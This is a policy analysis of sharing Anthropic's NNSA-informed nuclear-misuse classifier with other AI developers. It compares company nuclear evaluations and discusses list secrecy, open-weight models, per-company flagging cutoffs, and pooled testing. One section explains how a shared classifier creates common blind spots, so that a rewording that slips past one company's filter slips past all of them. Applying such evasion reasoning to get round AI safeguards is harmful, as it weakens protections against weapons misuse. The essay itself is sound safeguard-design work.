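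According to its *Research Update* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum held workshops in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Experts at the workshops warned that progress on nuclear risk would be hard without highly classified information. Anthropic had presented its partnership with the NNSA as a way to overcome this difficulty, but the Forum avoided it by setting weapons development aside and studying the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities. The Forum mentions classifiers only in brackets, as tools that "flag keywords", with a link to Anthropic's post. Its plans include tests that use no sensitive or classified information and so would not need the NNSA's list.

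The Forum also argues that nuclear material is a bigger obstacle for an attacker than knowledge, and that it is hard to single out nuclear knowledge that is harmful by itself. If that is right, a list of sensitive topics is less valuable than Anthropic suggests. But the Forum left weapons design out of its discussions, so its argument is stronger for attacks on facilities than for bomb-making.

The NNSA's list may also be unsuited to the threats the Forum studied. The Forum's experts worried that AI could help someone piece together public information about a site's weak points, plan an attack or deceive the staff. Someone asking about a storage site's layout and delivery schedule might never mention a weapon. A classifier for those conversations would need different indicators, perhaps written with the people who guard such sites.

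Since the offer, individual companies have described their own nuclear testing in varying detail. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that unnamed outside evaluators rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as moderate, on a scale of minimal, moderate, significant and catastrophic. They judged its answers too incomplete to give significant help. Google's own red teamers found that the model's nuclear answers were generally accurate and usable but added little to what was on the web. These findings are more detailed than what Anthropic or the NNSA has published about Claude. Google doesn't mention the NNSA or a shared classifier when describing these tests, although an unnamed evaluator could be a government body.

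Amazon widened its testing around the same time. For *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, published a month before Anthropic's offer, the consultancy Nemesys Insights had used 120 prompts, all on biology. By January 2026, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) had reported a Nemesys study with nearly 800 participants that also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The study found that the model was below Amazon's risk threshold overall but meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by strengthening its own filters and monitoring, apparently using the contractor's findings, since this part of the report does not mention the NNSA or Anthropic's classifier.

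xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists nuclear weapons among the risks the company assesses, but xAI tested the model only on biology and chemistry, and its input filters cover only chemical and biological knowledge. xAI says it emphasises biology because biological weapons probably have the greatest potential for harm. Of these three companies, xAI has the most obvious gap for a shared nuclear classifier to fill.

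OpenAI had its own sources of expertise before Anthropic made the offer. In 2024 it recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects to question a version of its o1 model that it had not trained to refuse. Its 2025 agreement with the weapons laboratories also included consultations on AI safety, Engadget reported. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* groups nuclear risk with chemical, biological and radiological risk, but this grouping does not show which filters the company uses. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Meta or Microsoft took up Anthropic's offer.

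When Anthropic announced that it was joining the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's AI programme, it listed developing the classifier among its "past projects" with the department but said nothing more about sharing it.

Companies rarely describe their filters in detail, so Google, Amazon and xAI could be using Anthropic's work without saying so. But companies normally say when they follow a voluntary standard, and none of the three has done so in these accounts. One sentence in a system card, stating whether a nuclear classifier runs and on what share of traffic, would let outsiders check adoption without revealing any indicators.

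### Who could receive the list

The list is unclassified but controlled, so Anthropic presumably cannot pass it on without the NNSA's agreement. The agency would have good reasons to refuse a developer in another country, or one with few staff and weak security. Even a large American company might have to keep the list from some of its staff, because it employs people from many countries.

A standard would achieve less if only a few big American companies adopted the classifier, because people it would flag could use another developer's model instead. Adopting it would still make those companies' models harder to misuse, which matters most while those models are the most capable available.

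The 2026 ban on Anthropic adds another obstacle, because other developers now know that a dispute with the Pentagon can interrupt a company's work with the NNSA. In one respect, though, they may find it easier to follow Anthropic's example. *OpenAI strikes deal with US Department of War* (Padmanabhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in February to run its models on the military's classified networks. The NNSA belongs to another department and would need its own approvals, but OpenAI will have solved some of the same technical problems.

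### Open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier. A company that hosts an open model could still monitor its users' conversations, but users could avoid this by running the model themselves or finding another host.

Publishing the classifier alongside the model would help honest hosts but have a considerable drawback. Anyone could test which topics it flags, with unlimited attempts and no monitoring. Filtering the training data is a more promising safeguard for these models.

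### Why each company would need its own cutoff

In the earlier example, a company has 5,000 nuclear conversations, 100 of them concerning. Its classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so about 66% of its flags are right. A second company might use the same classifier at the same cutoff and also have 100 concerning conversations, but have many customers in the power industry and 50,000 nuclear conversations.

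The second company would get about 499 wrong flags, and only 16% of its flags would be right. To match the first company, it would have to cut the error rate to about 0.1% by using a stricter cutoff, which would also miss more concerning conversations.

Each company would therefore have to set its cutoff using examples from its own users, and would face the same privacy and secrecy constraints as Anthropic. The second company might do better to exempt verified customers than to adjust the cutoff for everyone.

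### One list, the same blind spots

If every company used the same classifier, wording that got past it at one company would get past it everywhere. Whether this makes sharing a bad idea depends on whether the classifiers block conversations or only monitor them.

Suppose someone sends one concerning prompt to five companies, and each company's classifier misses 5.2% of such prompts. If the five classifiers make independent mistakes, the chance that at least one misses the prompt is

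1 − 0.948⁵ ≈ 23%.

If all five companies run the same classifier, the chance that at least one lets a harmful prompt through is only 5.2%. For classifiers that block, sharing is therefore better against someone who tries a prompt once at each company, but worse against someone who keeps rewording it, because a version that gets through at one company would get through at all five.

For classifiers that only monitor, independent mistakes are much more useful. The chance that all five would miss the prompt is about 4 in 10 million, compared with 5.2% for a shared classifier. But if only one company notices the prompt, the flag helps only if that company acts on it or warns the others.

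These figures assume that misses are random, but some are not, because the list cannot include secret subjects. A shared classifier would miss such a subject at every company, and five separate classifiers might too if the engineers who built them lacked clearances and didn't know the secret. Using different classifiers helps more in catching unusual wording than in making up for missing knowledge. A company could get much of the benefit of both approaches by running the shared classifier alongside its own and reviewing whatever either flags.

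### What sharing would add

Sharing the classifier would save a lot of time. About 16 months passed between the NNSA's first red teaming of Claude in April 2024 and the announcement of the classifier. Taking five more companies through the same process one after another would take more than six years. A company that received the finished classifier would mainly have to pay to run it and to review the conversations it flags. Reviewing is probably the larger cost, especially for a company with many users who are nuclear engineers.

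Companies could also learn more about rare events by pooling their experience. If six companies each saw one serious nuclear attempt every five years, together they would see one about every ten months. A description of how the person approached the subject might be enough to improve the others' filters, without sharing the conversation itself. Descriptions of false alarms would help too. Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged discussions of events in the Middle East, and any other company that used it could expect the same problem during the next crisis.

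Such exchanges could take place through the Forum. In its safety framework, published for the 2025 Paris AI summit, Amazon commits to sharing "threat patterns and indicators" and, where appropriate, its responses through bodies like the Forum. This commitment concerns adversaries who try to undermine the security of models, so it may not cover people who ask about weapons, but it could be extended to them.

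Pooling test prompts would also make the classifier's false-positive rate easier to measure. With roughly 81 benign prompts and no false positives, Anthropic could rule out only false-positive rates above about 3.6%. If six companies each wrote 81 different benign prompts and the classifier flagged none, that limit would fall to about 0.6%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts, which is a lot for one company to write but manageable for six. Benign prompts are also the easiest to share, because ordinary questions about reactors, medicine or history contain nothing secret.

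If the NNSA put the same questions to every company's model, it could also compare the models, at least in private, and tell each developer where it stood. Nobody can rank Google's, Amazon's and Anthropic's models from the published results, because Google's evaluators gave a grade of moderate, Amazon reports that its model fell below a threshold, and Anthropic publishes no nuclear results. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on Amazon's evaluations, also observe in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that existing tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse differ from one another. A common list would also give companies a single definition of a concerning conversation. But everyone would then depend on one agency's judgment, which outsiders cannot check.

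### A route for smaller developers

Sharing the classifier through the Forum would do little to help developers that aren't members. These companies may also lack the private government contacts that large laboratories have, which is why Zhang and Henderson call for a clear process for government safety tests.

With a clear process, a developer would know whom to contact, what level of capability calls for a test, how to deliver the model securely and how long the answer will take. The October 2024 memorandum covered part of this. A small developer could give its model to the NNSA, which could report whether the model needed a safeguard before release. The developer wouldn't need to receive the indicator list.

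The agency can already download and test any open-weight model after its release without permission, but by then the results could only inform decisions about the next model. To test a model before release, it needs the developer's cooperation, and a small company may not know that it should offer it. The White House's confidential testing framework would be an obvious place to explain the procedure, if the government published the framework.
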